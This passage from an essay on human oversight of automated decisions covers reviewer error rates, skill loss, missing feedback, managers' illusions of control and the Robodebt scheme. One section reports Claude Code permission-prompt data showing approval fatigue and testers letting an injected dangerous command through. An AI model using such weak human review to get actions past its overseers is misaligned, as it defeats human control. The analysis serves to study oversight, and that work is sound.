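Recruiters spent much longer on each application when they had the weaker software, as the model predicts. It is doubtful that the extra time made them more accurate than recruiters with the 85 per cent software, because the difference was one percentage point and could easily be chance. The difference was clearer, but still borderline, on a second measure that accounted for the recruiters' confidence in each decision.

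Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, notes that recruiters with the 85 per cent software would have done far better by accepting every recommendation. He adds that Dell'Acqua's descriptions of the two systems differed in wording as well as in percentages, so it is unclear what the recruiters were reacting to. Collins doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate but is more optimistic about the difference in effort.

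The recruiters' bigger problem was changing too many right answers. Even those who had been told, correctly, that their software was almost never wrong ended up with the wrong answer about 15 per cent of the time. Dell'Acqua's model leaves this out because, to keep the mathematics simple, he assumed that effort always leads to the right decision. He accepts that this is unrealistic, and recruiters working alone were wrong on more than a quarter of the applications.

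### Loss of skill

Reviewers may also lose the knowledge they need to recognise an error. Bainbridge argued that physical skills fade without use, that people recall knowledge more easily if they use it often, and that they acquire it only by acting and seeing the results. An operator who has spent years watching a machine may therefore have lost much of their skill by the time it fails, when they need more skill than usual. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of the time depended on operators who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would not have that experience.

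The same could happen at the lender. Its current underwriters may have assessed every kind of application before the system arrived, but new recruits see only the borderline ones. The hotline workers in Allegheny County who resisted some of the faulty scores had also learned their job before the score existed.

Bainbridge also observed that operators who ran a plant by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing. Someone who suddenly has to take over from an automatic system has not had this preparation and must act on very little information. A supervisor who gets an urgent message from an AI agent halfway through a long task has the same difficulty, because she has to work out what the agent has done before she can judge its next step.

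Bainbridge was reasoning from industrial plants and did not measure how fast people lose skills in office work. There is also some evidence that a system can teach its users. In Green and Chen's *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, 732 online workers each estimated how likely 40 borrowers were to default. Some made their own estimate, saw the software's prediction and then made a final estimate. Even their first estimates were better than those of people who never saw any predictions, averaging 0.799 compared with 0.757 on a scale where 1 is perfect and answering "50 per cent" every time earns 0.75. But these workers had to make their own estimate before seeing each prediction, and an underwriter who starts from the system's recommendation gets less of that practice.

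### When reviewing decisions lowers accuracy

Even a reviewer who catches many errors can do more harm than good. Let e be the share of the system's decisions that are wrong, h the reviewer's catch rate and f her false-alarm rate. For yes-or-no decisions, changing a wrong decision makes it right and changing a right one makes it wrong. Review therefore raises accuracy only if

h × e > f × (1 − e).

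The left side is the share of all decisions that the reviewer corrects, and the right side is the share that she spoils.

Suppose 2 per cent of the lender's 10,000 weekly decisions are wrong, meaning that someone who had checked every document thoroughly would have decided differently. That makes 200 wrong decisions and 9,800 right ones. A reviewer who looks at all of them, correcting 50 per cent of the wrong decisions and mistakenly overturning 5 per cent of the right ones, fixes 100 errors and introduces 490. Accuracy falls from 98 to 94.1 per cent.

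Even if the reviewer caught all 200 errors, spoiling 490 right decisions would leave accuracy at 95.1 per cent, lower than without her. If she catches 50 per cent of the errors, she improves accuracy only if her false-alarm rate stays below about 1 per cent. That is a demanding standard, given that Dell'Acqua's recruiters wrongly departed from nearly perfect software about 15 per cent of the time.

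With the same catch and false-alarm rates, the reviewer would improve accuracy if more than about 9 per cent of the system's decisions were wrong. A firm could therefore introduce review when its system is new and unreliable, see that it helps, and keep it after the system has improved so much that review lowers accuracy.

Most firms don't have the staff to review every decision. The table shows what the reviewer achieves if she sees only a tenth of them, chosen either at random or because they are close to the cutoff. It assumes that half of the 200 errors are among the borderline cases.

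| Decisions reviewed | Errors corrected | Right decisions spoiled | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 98.0% |
| All 10,000 | 100 | 490 | 94.1% |
| 1,000 at random | 10 | 49 | 97.6% |
| 1,000 borderline cases | 50 | 45 | 98.05% |

A reviewer who checks a random tenth of cases catches about 10 of the 200 errors. If she concentrates on borderline cases, she catches about 50, which makes review just about worthwhile. The other 150 errors still get through, including 100 in cases that no one looked at.

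The cost of errors matters to a lender as well as their number. Lending to someone who doesn't repay can lose most of the loan, while refusing a good borrower loses only the profit on it. If the reviewer checks all 10,000 decisions, she still leaves the lender better off as long as each error she corrects would have cost more than 4.9 times as much as each one she introduces. That could well be true if most of her corrections stop bad loans, but it is unlikely if most of them approve people whom the system wrongly refused.

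### What people and AI achieved together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each measured how well people did alone, the AI did alone and the two did together. In nearly all of them, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. On average, people with AI outperformed people without it by 0.64 standard deviations, but did 0.23 standard deviations worse than either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better.

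The first result can easily mislead a firm. If the firm compares its reviewers' decisions with those they made before they had the software, it will probably see an improvement and credit the combination of reviewers and software, even though the software alone might have done better still.

Results depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. Where the AI was better, adding a person reduced performance by 0.54 standard deviations compared with the AI alone. Where people were better, the combination beat people alone by 0.46 standard deviations. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with one team's experiments, which used the same design for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 69 per cent. In identifying birds, people were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent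 and the two together 90 per cent.

Human review clearly worked in the bird task. For accuracy to rise from 73 to 90 per cent, people must have corrected at least 63 per cent of the AI's mistakes, and more if they also changed some of its right answers to wrong ones. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at deciding when to trust the AI.

Steyvers and Kumar (2024) argue in *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* that the person and the AI need to make different mistakes. If one is much more accurate and both go wrong on the same cases, even the best use of the AI's advice can't make the pair more accurate than the better one alone. For an underwriter, that means using information beyond the score and its inputs, such as what they learn from calling the applicant's employer.

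People can also learn when to rely on an AI. Steyvers and Kumar describe experiments by Tejeda and colleagues in which participants made many decisions with an AI's help. The participants considered their own confidence, the AI's stated confidence and its general accuracy, and their strategy was close to the best available. Steyvers and Kumar caution that many laboratory tasks are simpler than the work people do with complex industrial systems.

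Vaccaro and colleagues pooled experiments on systems much weaker than today's, so their average is a poor guide to any current system. But if performance still depends on whether the person or the AI is better alone, progress in AI since then has increased the number of tasks in which a human reviewer lowers accuracy. This applies mainly to choices between fixed options, such as approving or refusing a loan. In tasks such as writing, people and AI together seemed to do better than either alone, though the studies included too few such tasks to be sure.

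### Approving an AI agent's requests

An AI agent can ask for permission before each risky action, which gives its user direct control. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, works this way in its manual mode. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how many such requests lead to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of the agent's permission requests. That figure alone does not show carelessness, since most of the commands are probably safe. Users reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent presents for a whole piece of work, so they evidently read some of what it shows them, although a user may reject a plan because she has changed her mind rather than because she has found a mistake.

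Anthropic commissioned an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked on a coding task. At some point, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. Fatigue may explain the fall, but testers who click through requests quickly may also have been more likely to reach the fiftieth.

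Anthropic also ran the same commands through an automated check, which blocked 89 per cent of them. The testers refused only six of the commands that the check allowed. If every command had needed to pass both, 89.6 per cent would have been blocked, so the testers would have added almost nothing to the automated check.

Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was making the automated check the default. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, where a bad command could not destroy anything they cared about, so the experiment probably understates how careful people are with their own work. It also measured only the catch rate, and to judge whether either kind of review is worthwhile, a firm would also need to know how often it blocks safe commands.

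According to Anthropic, 62 per cent of users had at some point given up some of their control, either by turning off all approval requests or by telling the agent to stop asking about a type of command that covers most of what it can do on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the requests turned off. A manager who believes that the agent "asks before acting" might not know that her staff have changed this.

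### Do reviewers know how much they miss?

Reviewers in these experiments were not asked to estimate what share of the system's errors they had caught. The results therefore show that catch rates can be low, but not that reviewers overestimate them. A programmer who clicks "approve" without reading may be well aware that they aren't checking for errors.

Indirect evidence suggests that reviewers judge their own performance poorly. After the task, Green and Chen asked their loan participants, and another 1,156 people who had predicted the behaviour of criminal defendants, how confident they were in their decisions. In no version of the experiment had the more confident people predicted significantly better, and in two versions of the loan task they had predicted worse. A firm therefore can't find its best reviewers by asking who feels sure. These results don't show whether the average participant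 was overconfident, since the answers ran from "not at all" to "extremely" and can't be compared with an accuracy score. Sele and Chugunova's results come closer to showing a false sense of having helped, because their participants were more confident when they could change the estimates, even though they did slightly worse.

Participants also failed to recognise when the software was doing well. Each saw a different set of 40 predictions, and those who saw more accurate sets did not rate the software more highly. Forty cases may be too few to judge by, because whether a borrower defaults is partly luck. An underwriter has even less evidence, because they see no outcomes for months or years.

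Experienced professionals can be wrong about what they checked. Mosier, Skitka and Heers had airline pilots fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. Pilots who said they felt accountable for how they worked with the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors, but the researchers' attempt to make some pilots more accountable had no significant effect. When pilots described how they had reached their decisions, they were likely to remember seeing signals they had expected but that were never there. If underwriters do the same, they may sincerely report having checked a document they never opened.

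## Why experience does not correct the belief

A head of lending can see how thousands of her own decisions turned out over ten years and still not know how much good they do. Einhorn and Hogarth (1981), in *Behavioral Decision Theory*, summarise their 1978 model of how people stay confident in poor judgement. A person judges a set of cases, accepts the ones she thinks well of, and later looks at how those turned out. She seldom finds out about the ones she rejected. Her success rate also depends on how good the cases already were and on what she did for them after accepting them, so she can get good results without judging well.

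### Eighty repayments out of a hundred

Suppose the lender's system declined 1,000 applicants, and managers went through the list and approved 100 of them. Eighty repaid. The managers seem to have found 80 good borrowers whom the system had missed, but whether they showed any skill depends on the other terms in this formula:

P(success | accepted) = P(accepted | success) × P(success) / P(accepted)

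Success means that an applicant repays the loan, or would have repaid it if approved. P(success) is the base rate, the share of all 1,000 applicants who would repay if approved. P(accepted) is the share of all applicants the managers approved, here 0.1, and P(accepted | success) is the share they approved among applicants who would repay. Skilled managers approve applicants who would repay at a higher rate than applicants in general. If the managers have no skill, the two rates are equal and cancel out, so the success rate among approved applicants equals the base rate.

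If managers approve 100 of 1,000 applicants the system declined, and 80 of the 100 repay, their success rate is 80 per cent. If 80 per cent of all the declined applicants would have repaid, picking names at random would have done as well. The same result would be better than chance if that share were lower, and worse if it were higher.

| Share of the 1,000 who would have repaid | Repayments expected from 100 picked at random | Repayments from the managers' 100 |
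|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 80 |
| 80% | 80 | 80 |
| 90% | 90 | 80 |

The managers can't tell how good they are at picking borrowers who will repay, because nobody lent to the other 900 applicants. If half of those applicants would have repaid, the managers are very good at it, but if 90 per cent would have, they are worse than chance.

A high share of the applicants a lender declines could realistically be people who would have repaid. In the OCC's worked example, a cutoff of 220 excludes 1,500 of 2,500 borrowers, and the figures imply that about 90 per cent of those 1,500 would never have fallen behind. The bank may still be right to refuse them, given what a default costs.

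Managers with some skill can raise their success rate by approving fewer applicants. If they approve only the 20 they feel surest about, a larger share will probably repay. But their judgment has not improved, and they have turned away more good borrowers.

What happens after acceptance also affects the results. Suppose the underwriters phone all 100 borrowers to remind them about payments, and the calls prevent five defaults. Without the calls, only 75 would have repaid, which is worse than a random choice if the base rate is 80 per cent. Einhorn and Hogarth give the example of a waiter who thinks he can predict which customers will tip well and gives them better service. The tips seem to prove him right. He could test his judgement by serving some of the promising customers badly and some of the others well, but if his judgement is good, the test will cost him money, so he may reasonably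 prefer not to find out.

*The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) describes an early 20th-century New York doctor who was famous for diagnosing typhoid early by feeling patients' tongues. His predictions always came true because he was spreading the disease with his hands. A lender could also make its own predictions come true by charging higher interest to borrowers it considers risky, which makes their loans harder to repay.

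Einhorn and Hogarth found a wide range of conditions in which people could learn to place too much confidence in poor judgement and continue to do so. Their model doesn't show how many managers work in such conditions.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

Machine learning researchers call the problem of missing outcomes "selective labels". *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (Wei, 2020) describes it in hiring as well as lending and bail.

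*Is Your Machine Better Than You?* (de Véricourt and Gurkan, 2023) models how missing outcomes affect someone who supervises a machine. The model fits a doctor who receives a machine's advice on whether to perform a biopsy. She learns whether the machine was right only if she performs one, so when she overrules its advice to do a biopsy, she gets no evidence that she should have listened. In the model, such a supervisor may keep overruling the machine regularly and never determine whether it is better than she is. She may also wrongly come to believe that it is better. Missing outcomes can therefore leave people with too little faith in their own judgement as well as too much.

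ESMT Berlin (2023), the business school where both researchers work, points out that a person who keeps overriding a good algorithm may never have had the chance to learn that it is better, and may not be averse to algorithms at all.

Better record-keeping solves only part of this. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) examines what statisticians can infer about algorithms from such incomplete data. If a judge acted on something the records leave out, such as how a defendant behaved in court, the data may only narrow the answer to a range. To get a single figure, the paper assumes, among other things, that cases with the same recorded details have the same outcomes on average, whether or not anyone observed those outcomes.

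### No record of the alternative

Even when managers see how an accepted case turned out, they don't see how it would have turned out if they had treated it differently. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) argues that many prediction methods wrongly assume that past decisions had no effect on the outcomes in the data. Suppose underwriters phone every borrower with an unstable job, and most of those borrowers repay as a result. A scoring model built on these records will rate such borrowers as fairly safe. If the lender then stops the calls because the scores look good, more of the loans will default.

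The timing of interventions makes them look effective. Managers tend to step in after a bad week, and a very bad week is usually followed by a better one. Suppose the share of borrowers who miss their first payment varies from week to week purely by chance, and managers tighten the settings after the worst tenth of weeks. The next week will be better 95 per cent of the time, even if the new settings do nothing. A manager who has done this 20 times will have seen about 19 improvements.

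Sometimes a bad result does signal a real change. Einhorn and Hogarth give the example of large losses at the carmaker Chrysler. If the business was stable, the losses should have shrunk towards the usual level, but if the management was getting worse, even larger losses were likely. The head of lending has the same problem after a bad week. If she acts and arrears fall, she can't tell whether she stopped a decline or changed the settings just before a recovery that would have happened anyway. A planner with a what-if tool also never sees the result of the plan she would have chosen without it.

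### Taking credit for good results

Self-serving attribution is the tendency to credit success to oneself and blame failure on circumstances. A head of lending might attribute a good quarter to the cutoff she set and a bad one to the economy. After ten good quarters and ten bad ones, she would count ten pieces of evidence for her skill and none against it, so more years like these would strengthen her belief.

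Vanity could explain this, but so could the control heuristic, because she meant the cutoff to reduce defaults.

*Persistent Overconfidence and Biased Memory* (Huffman, Raymond and Shvets, 2023) shows how managers can keep a flattering view of their own performance despite regular feedback. The study looked at a chain of food and drink shops that ranks its store managers every quarter. Each manager receives the full ranking and discusses it with a superior. The managers have good reason to pay attention, because the median bonus is about 22 per cent of base salary. The study measured their memory and confidence, but not how they explained their results.

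In late 2015, the researchers asked 239 managers to predict which fifth of the next ranking they would be in, and offered about $22 for a correct answer. They compared the predictions with those of a statistical model based on each manager's past results. Among the 77 managers with a long enough record, 48 per cent predicted a higher fifth than the model did, and 21 per cent a lower one. Experience didn't seem to help, since managers with at least two years in the job predicted correctly 35 per cent of the time, and newer managers 36 per cent.

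Huffman and colleagues also asked managers to recall a ranking they had received about two months earlier. The best performers remembered it accurately. Overall, 56 per cent remembered ranking more than ten places better than they had, and 24 per cent remembered ranking more than ten places worse. Managers with flattering memories were about 20 percentage points more likely to be overconfident about the next ranking. This doesn't prove that the memories caused the overconfidence, since a wish to think well of oneself could produce both.

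The overconfident managers did not perform worse than the others. But they tended to employ fewer assistant managers, and in an experiment on delegation, they gave employees less discretion. Managers who overrate their own performance may therefore keep more decisions for themselves, though the study didn't measure how much control they thought they had.

### Near misses

Suppose a lender's AI agent prepares 400 loan offers with the wrong interest rate. An employee notices only because one is for her cousin, and she stops them all before they go out. The head of lending could conclude that human oversight works, or that nothing in her procedures would have stopped the offers.

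In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) define near misses as events in which chance helped to prevent a failure. They argue that managers tend to count these events as successes and feel safer afterwards. In one experiment, they gave all participants information about past failures but told only some of them about near misses as well. Those who knew about the near misses were more willing to take a risk. Near misses can make a person feel less at risk even if the risk she would calculate stays the same.

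Suppose each fault like the one in the loan offers has a one-in-five chance of reaching customers. There is a 41 per cent chance that none of four in a row will reach them. The head of lending may then feel that her safeguards have passed four tests, but the next fault still has a one-in-five chance of reaching customers.

Decision theorists recommend judging a decision by how the person made it, because the outcome depends partly on luck. Einhorn and Hogarth doubt that people can ignore outcomes, because outcomes are easy to see and judging the process requires a good understanding of the task. A manager reviewing the incident can see that no customer received a wrong offer. To recognise how close the firm came to sending one, she has to ask who would have noticed if the cousin had not applied.

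In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) found that people who see a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimate the danger and take more risks. People who see it as a disaster that almost happened may take precautions instead. The study covers lucky escapes and excludes crises that people avert by a last-minute effort. If a routine check of interest rates had caught the 400 offers, the head of lending would have had good reason to trust that check more.

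### Rare, delayed and scattered harm

A safeguard against a rare disaster gets little testing. If the lender has a 10 per cent chance of a serious failure each year without any safeguard, it still has a 59 per cent chance of going five years without a failure. Five such years are therefore only about 1.7 times as likely with a perfect safeguard as with a useless one, but the manager who introduced the safeguard may feel that they prove it works.

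When harm takes years to appear, the person who caused it may have left. The store managers in Huffman and colleagues' study had typically been in their current shop for only five quarters. If lending managers change posts as often, many will move on before the outcomes of their first loans are known. Those who stay may apply old lessons to new conditions. Hogarth and colleagues describe a personnel manager who trusts a test that used to pick good recruits. She doesn't know that the local university has lowered its admission standards and that the strongest candidates no longer apply.

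Scattered harm can escape notice even if it is common. Suppose the system misreads one type of employment contract and wrongly recommends refusing 40 borderline applicants a week. If 20 underwriters share the week's 1,000 borderline cases, each sees about two of these errors among 50 applications and can easily dismiss them as coincidence. Most of the applicants try another lender instead of complaining, so complaints don't reveal the pattern either.

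Beliefs formed from bad experiences can also be hard to correct. Hogarth and colleagues describe the "hot stove" effect, in which people avoid anything that went badly the first time and so never learn whether it would have gone better later. A manager whose first instruction to an AI agent backfires may stop giving it instructions and continue to underestimate how much a better instruction could achieve.

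### When experience does teach

Hogarth and colleagues call a learning environment "kind" if feedback is accurate and plentiful and the cases people learn from match those they will later judge. In a "wicked" environment, feedback is missing or misleading. Chance alone doesn't make an environment wicked, because people can reduce the effect of luck by seeing more cases. But more cases may not help if the same type of case is always missing.

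People can learn well from feedback that is accurate and plentiful. In Hogarth and Soyer's experiments, participants watched the results of a chance process one after another. They then gave quite accurate answers to probability questions that people usually get wrong.

To learn how much difference she makes, a manager needs outcomes that arrive quickly, cover all the relevant cases and allow a comparison with what happens when she acts differently. Some of her work can meet these conditions. If an AI agent reminds applicants to send a missing payslip, she can see within days who sent one and use applicants who got no reminder as a comparison group.

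Even good feedback may not correct overconfidence. The store managers received a complete ranking of all managers every quarter, yet many remained overconfident. The feedback did constrain their beliefs, since the ranks they remembered correlated with their actual ranks (0.71).

People can also spoil good feedback by choosing which cases to check. An underwriter who suspects a forged payslip can phone the employer and get an answer the next day. If she phones only about payslips that look suspicious, she learns how often her suspicions are right but nothing about the forgeries that fooled her. To find those, she also has to phone about some payslips that look genuine.

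## How rank, reports and targets mislead managers

An underwriter who doubts a payslip can phone the employer, but the head of lending seldom sees payslips. She learns about the automated system from reports and targets that other people prepare, and can change it only with the help of a vendor and several departments. Yet her rank may make her feel more in control than her staff do.

### Power and the sense of control

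In *Illusory Control* (2009), Fast, Gruenfeld and colleagues tested whether power makes people overestimate their influence. In one experiment, they asked some people to recall having power over someone, and others to recall someone having power over them. Everyone could then win a prize on the roll of a die, and chose whether to roll it themselves or let the experimenter do it. Overall, 73 per cent chose to roll, and those who had recalled having power were the most likely to. In another experiment, the researchers assigned people to be managers or subordinates, and the managers reported more control over outcomes that neither role could affect.

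Choosing to roll the die is weak evidence of an illusion of control, because rolling was free and people may simply have enjoyed it. Few of Bartling and colleagues' principals would pay to roll a die themselves. The managers' reports of control come closer to showing an illusion.

It is unclear how well these results would replicate. FORRT's list of replications of studies from *Psychological Science*, the journal that published the results, has no entry for the paper. Lammers and colleagues found that asking people to recall having power has weaker or even opposite effects when they struggle to think of an example. They may take the difficulty as a sign that they seldom have power.

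Many studies of power also lack the control conditions needed to tell the effects of having power from the effects of lacking it, according to *Low power individuals in social power research* (Schaerer, du Plessis and colleagues, 2018). If managers report more control than their subordinates do, the managers may be overestimating their control, or the subordinates may be underestimating theirs.

Körner, Schütz and Petersen (2024), in *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees*, ran three preregistered studies with 607 people. To make some participants feel powerful, they had them imagine choosing a flatmate from a list of applicants, while others imagined urgently needing a room. Power made people more overconfident in general. But it had little effect on the illusion of explanatory depth, people's tendency to think they understand how a device works until they have to explain it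 step by step. If the same is true at work, promotion could make a head of lending more confident in her decisions without making her think she understands the scoring model any better.

### Executives and risk

In *Managerial Perspectives on Risk and Risk Taking*, March and Shapira (1987) compared how executives think about risk with what decision theory recommends. They found that managers pay little attention to probability estimates and distinguish sharply between gambling, where they would have to accept the odds, and taking risks, where they expect to improve the odds through skill and information.

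That expectation is often reasonable. A lender can reduce its losses by checking more documents, whereas a roulette player can't change the odds. It becomes a problem when a manager assumes she can control a risk but doesn't know how she would do it. Suppose the head of lending hears that an AI agent has a 2 per cent chance of a serious failure each month. She may reply that her team will manage the risk, but it stays at 2 per cent unless somebody changes something.

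Promotion may strengthen managers' belief that they can beat the odds. Suppose 320 junior managers each have an even chance of a good year, purely by luck. If the firm promotes everyone who has five good years in a row, it will promote about ten people, none of whom has had a bad year that might have made them doubt they could beat the odds. In a real firm some of the ten would be skilled, but their records alone wouldn't show which.

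*Forecasting and Planning*, a 1981 review, argued that the illusion of control was likely to cause serious errors in corporate planning. Durand (2003), in *Predicting a firm's forecasting ability*, looked for the illusion in French manufacturing firms. Firms with a stronger "organisational illusion of control" made more optimistic forecasts. Firms that invested relatively more in market information were less optimistic, and the illusion had less effect on their forecasts. This fits the idea that better information limits confidence, though firms that buy more information may also differ in other ways. Durand studied forecasts, and a firm can be too optimistic about its market without overestimating its influence over it.

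### What happens to bad news

Managers also depend on subordinates to tell them when something is wrong. Snow, Keil and Wallace (2007) reviewed the records of 56 experienced software project managers. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Pitfalls of Project Status Reporting*, the project managers wrote biased status reports 60 per cent of the time and were more than twice as likely to make things look better than they were as to make them look worse. An executive could therefore think a project is in better or worse shape than it is.

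Staff may slant a report because they want to seem competent, and some are just optimistic. *Biased project status reports*, a survey of 91 professionals who had worked on government systems, found more bias in projects that were large, important or had too few controls. An executive's own conduct also affects what she is told, because project managers decide what to report partly based on how much power she has and how much they trust her.

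A report can also be wrong when its author is honest. *A Framework for Assessing the Reliability of Software Project Status Reports* separates error (misjudging how a project is going) from bias (deliberately presenting it as better than the reporter believes it is). In the paper's model, the two together can make a project's reported status very different from its true status, and the amount of bias strongly affects the result.

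The lender's weekly reports could lose information in both ways. Suppose the system has a problem in 100 of 500 weeks. The analyst notices it in 80 and reports it in 60. Her manager, who hopes to fix some of the problems before anyone asks, passes on 40. If nobody raises a false alarm, the head of lending receives 460 reassuring reports, and 60 of them are wrong. A reassuring report therefore lowers the chance that the system has a problem only from 20 per cent to 13 per cent.

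Summaries can hide a fault even when everyone reports honestly. Suppose the lender has staff recheck a sample of files, and the dashboard turns red if more than 3 per cent of decisions are wrong. Normally 2 per cent are. A software update then raises the error rate to 20 per cent for applicants paid by the day, who make up 5 per cent of all applicants. The overall rate rises to 2.9 per cent, and the dashboard stays green. The analyst who prepared the figures may have seen the problem in a more detailed table, but each manager above her wants a shorter report.

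Sending in auditors can increase misreporting, according to research by Keil, Iacovou and colleagues reported in Carrier Management (2014). The researchers describe a cycle of mistrust, in which people who expect auditors to use information against them have a reason to tell the auditors less.

Bad news can also reach senior people without changing what happens. HealthCare.gov, the US government's health insurance website, cost $630 million and worked badly when it opened in October 2013. An outside consulting firm gave a clear warning in late March, and some senior White House officials were briefed on it in April, according to MIT Sloan Management Review. Some members of Congress said they had heard as late as September that the project was on track. The officials had information that the lawmakers lacked, so they cannot be assumed to have shared the lawmakers' mistaken belief.

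All this research concerns projects still in development. A lending system already in use produces its own figures, which staff may find harder to slant than a written opinion about progress, though people still choose which figures go on the dashboard.

### When a target replaces the goal

A lender wants loans that borrowers can repay, but it takes years to find out whether they will. The lender may therefore give its managers a target for something quicker to measure, such as the share of borrowers who fall behind in the first three months. Managers can then start to treat that share as if it were the quality of the loans.

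Choi, Hecht and Tayler named this mistake surrogation in *Lost in Translation* (2012). In two experiments, they found that it was more common when people's pay depended on one measure of a strategic goal than on several. Paying managers on several measures may therefore help, but probably not much if all the measures leave out the same thing.

Suppose the lender pays its managers to reduce early arrears. The managers make the first three payments very small and have the vendor retrain the scoring model to predict which borrowers will make those payments. They also ask underwriters to work faster, so the underwriters accept more of the system's recommendations. The table shows what could happen.

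| | Before | After | On the dashboard? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions made within an hour | 90% | 97% | Yes |
| Recommendations that underwriters change | 8% | 3% | Yes |
| Borrowers behind after three months | 2% | 1% | Yes |
| Borrowers who go 90 days behind within two years | 5% | 8% | No |

Every figure on the dashboard is accurate and has improved. The system is now choosing borrowers who can make three small payments, but many of them can't afford the larger payments that follow. If the lender makes 6,000 loans a week, it will make about 18,700 additional bad loans in the two years before the first full results arrive.

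The managers in this example do control early arrears, since their actions lowered the figure, but they wrongly assume that they have also improved the loans. Zalando's category managers were in a similar position when their discounts raised sales but reduced profit. March and Shapira found that executives' decisions depend heavily on how their attention is drawn to critical performance targets, so a manager close to missing a target may be especially unlikely to ask what it leaves out.

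### Nobody can change the system alone

Suppose the head of lending discovers that the score treats a career break as a sign of risk, and that parents returning to work are being refused loans they could repay. She has formal authority over lending and tells her staff to fix the problem.

Operations can lower the cutoff, but that would also admit riskier applicants who have never taken a break. The vendor can change the score, but it wants evidence of an error first, and it releases one version a year to all its clients. The data team has that evidence in customer records, but the contract doesn't allow it to share them. The legal department could renegotiate the contract, but it has no reason to until somebody shows that the score is wrong.

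Each department controls its own part and may reasonably assume that another can solve the problem. Sterz and colleagues' conditions for effective oversight include power over the system and enough knowledge of the situation. At the lender, the vendor has the power and the data team has the knowledge, so listing everyone's powers would make the firm look better able to correct the score than it is. If each of the four has a 70 per cent chance of doing its part this year, and their decisions are independent, the chance that all four do is 24 per cent.

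Dividing responsibility can help, since a legal department that can block changes may stop a harmful one and a vendor that tests each release may prevent new errors. But the head of lending overestimates her control if she thinks her right to instruct each department means she can get the score changed quickly.

### How Robodebt calculated debts

From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government ran a scheme, popularly known as Robodebt, to recover alleged welfare overpayments. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, published its report in 2023.

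Benefits depended on a person's earnings in each fortnight, which recipients reported fortnightly. The tax office's figures came from employers and usually covered a much longer period. When the two sets of records didn't match, the system sent the recipient a request to explain the difference. If she didn't reply, or no longer had payslips from several years earlier, the system spread her earnings evenly over the period the employer had given, which could be a whole year. It then used the average as her earnings for every fortnight.

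Suppose a woman is unemployed for 13 fortnights and correctly reports no earnings. She then finds a job, stops claiming benefits, and earns $2,000 in each of the next 13 fortnights. The system averages her $26,000 for the year over 26 fortnights, so it treats her as having had $1,000 in unreported earnings in each fortnight on benefits. If benefits fall by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100 a fortnight, it calculates an overpayment of $450 a fortnight and a total debt of $5,850, although she owes nothing.

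The Robodebt software did what its designers intended. Officials could have confirmed through thorough testing that it followed its instructions, and it would still have produced false debts. Before the scheme, compliance officers had often obtained payroll records from employers. Robodebt required recipients to find the evidence themselves, which allowed the government to pursue far more cases with fewer staff.

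In 2021 the Federal Court of Australia found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. The Royal Commission heard from the mothers of two young men who had taken their own lives after the government pursued them for debts.

### What officials knew and what ministers heard

Two departments shared responsibility for the scheme. The Department of Social Services was in charge of welfare policy and law, while the Department of Human Services paid benefits and ran the software. In late 2014, before the government adopted the scheme, lawyers at Social Services advised that averaging was inconsistent with the law. In a February 2015 briefing, Human Services told Scott Morrison, then the minister for social services, that the proposal would require new legislation.

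The proposal that went to cabinet a few weeks later stated that no new legislation was needed and didn't mention averaging. A minister who read only that document would have had no reason to suspect that the scheme depended on an unlawful calculation. The Commission found that Morrison allowed cabinet to be misled, because he had seen the earlier warning and failed to ask why it had disappeared. Morrison rejected the finding.

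Warnings continued after the scheme began. In early 2017, a compliance officer named Colleen Taylor wrote to Kathryn Campbell, the head of Human Services, explaining how the system produced false debts. Members of a tribunal that hears appeals against government decisions began ruling that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The department did not appeal those rulings and kept using averaging in other cases. An appeal might have led to a public ruling that applied more widely.

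In 2018, the law firm Clayton Utz gave Social Services draft advice that the method was unlawful. The department left the advice in draft, and the scheme continued. The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, about two months after its Solicitor-General advised that doing so was unlawful.

The savings target made the scheme harder to stop. The government had announced the scheme as a way to save more than A$1 billion, and a debt counted towards the savings whether or not the person owed it. Checking each case properly would have reduced the number of debts and raised the cost of finding them. Higher savings could therefore look like better control of welfare spending even when they came from false debts.

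### Concealment or illusion?

Some of the people responsible for Robodebt were hiding what they knew, and officials who conceal a defect may have an accurate idea of what the system is doing. The Commission concluded that Campbell knew the cabinet proposal was misleading and stayed silent, because Morrison wanted the scheme and the government could not achieve the promised savings without averaging. Campbell had argued that the misleading proposal was an oversight. The Commission also found that the two departments misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, an independent official who investigated the scheme in 2017.

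Cabinet ministers who relied on the 2015 proposal may have believed they were approving a lawful way to recover real overpayments. If so, they overestimated how well the scheme would achieve their goal. But they had been misled, and with accurate information they might have judged their control correctly. Their belief can be explained without the psychological errors found in experiments.

Morrison's case is harder to classify. According to the Commission, he had enough information to know he should ask a question, but he didn't ask it. Someone who does this may be overconfident, or may prefer not to hear the answer. The Commission investigated who knew what and whether they had met their responsibilities. It didn't measure how much control anyone thought they had.

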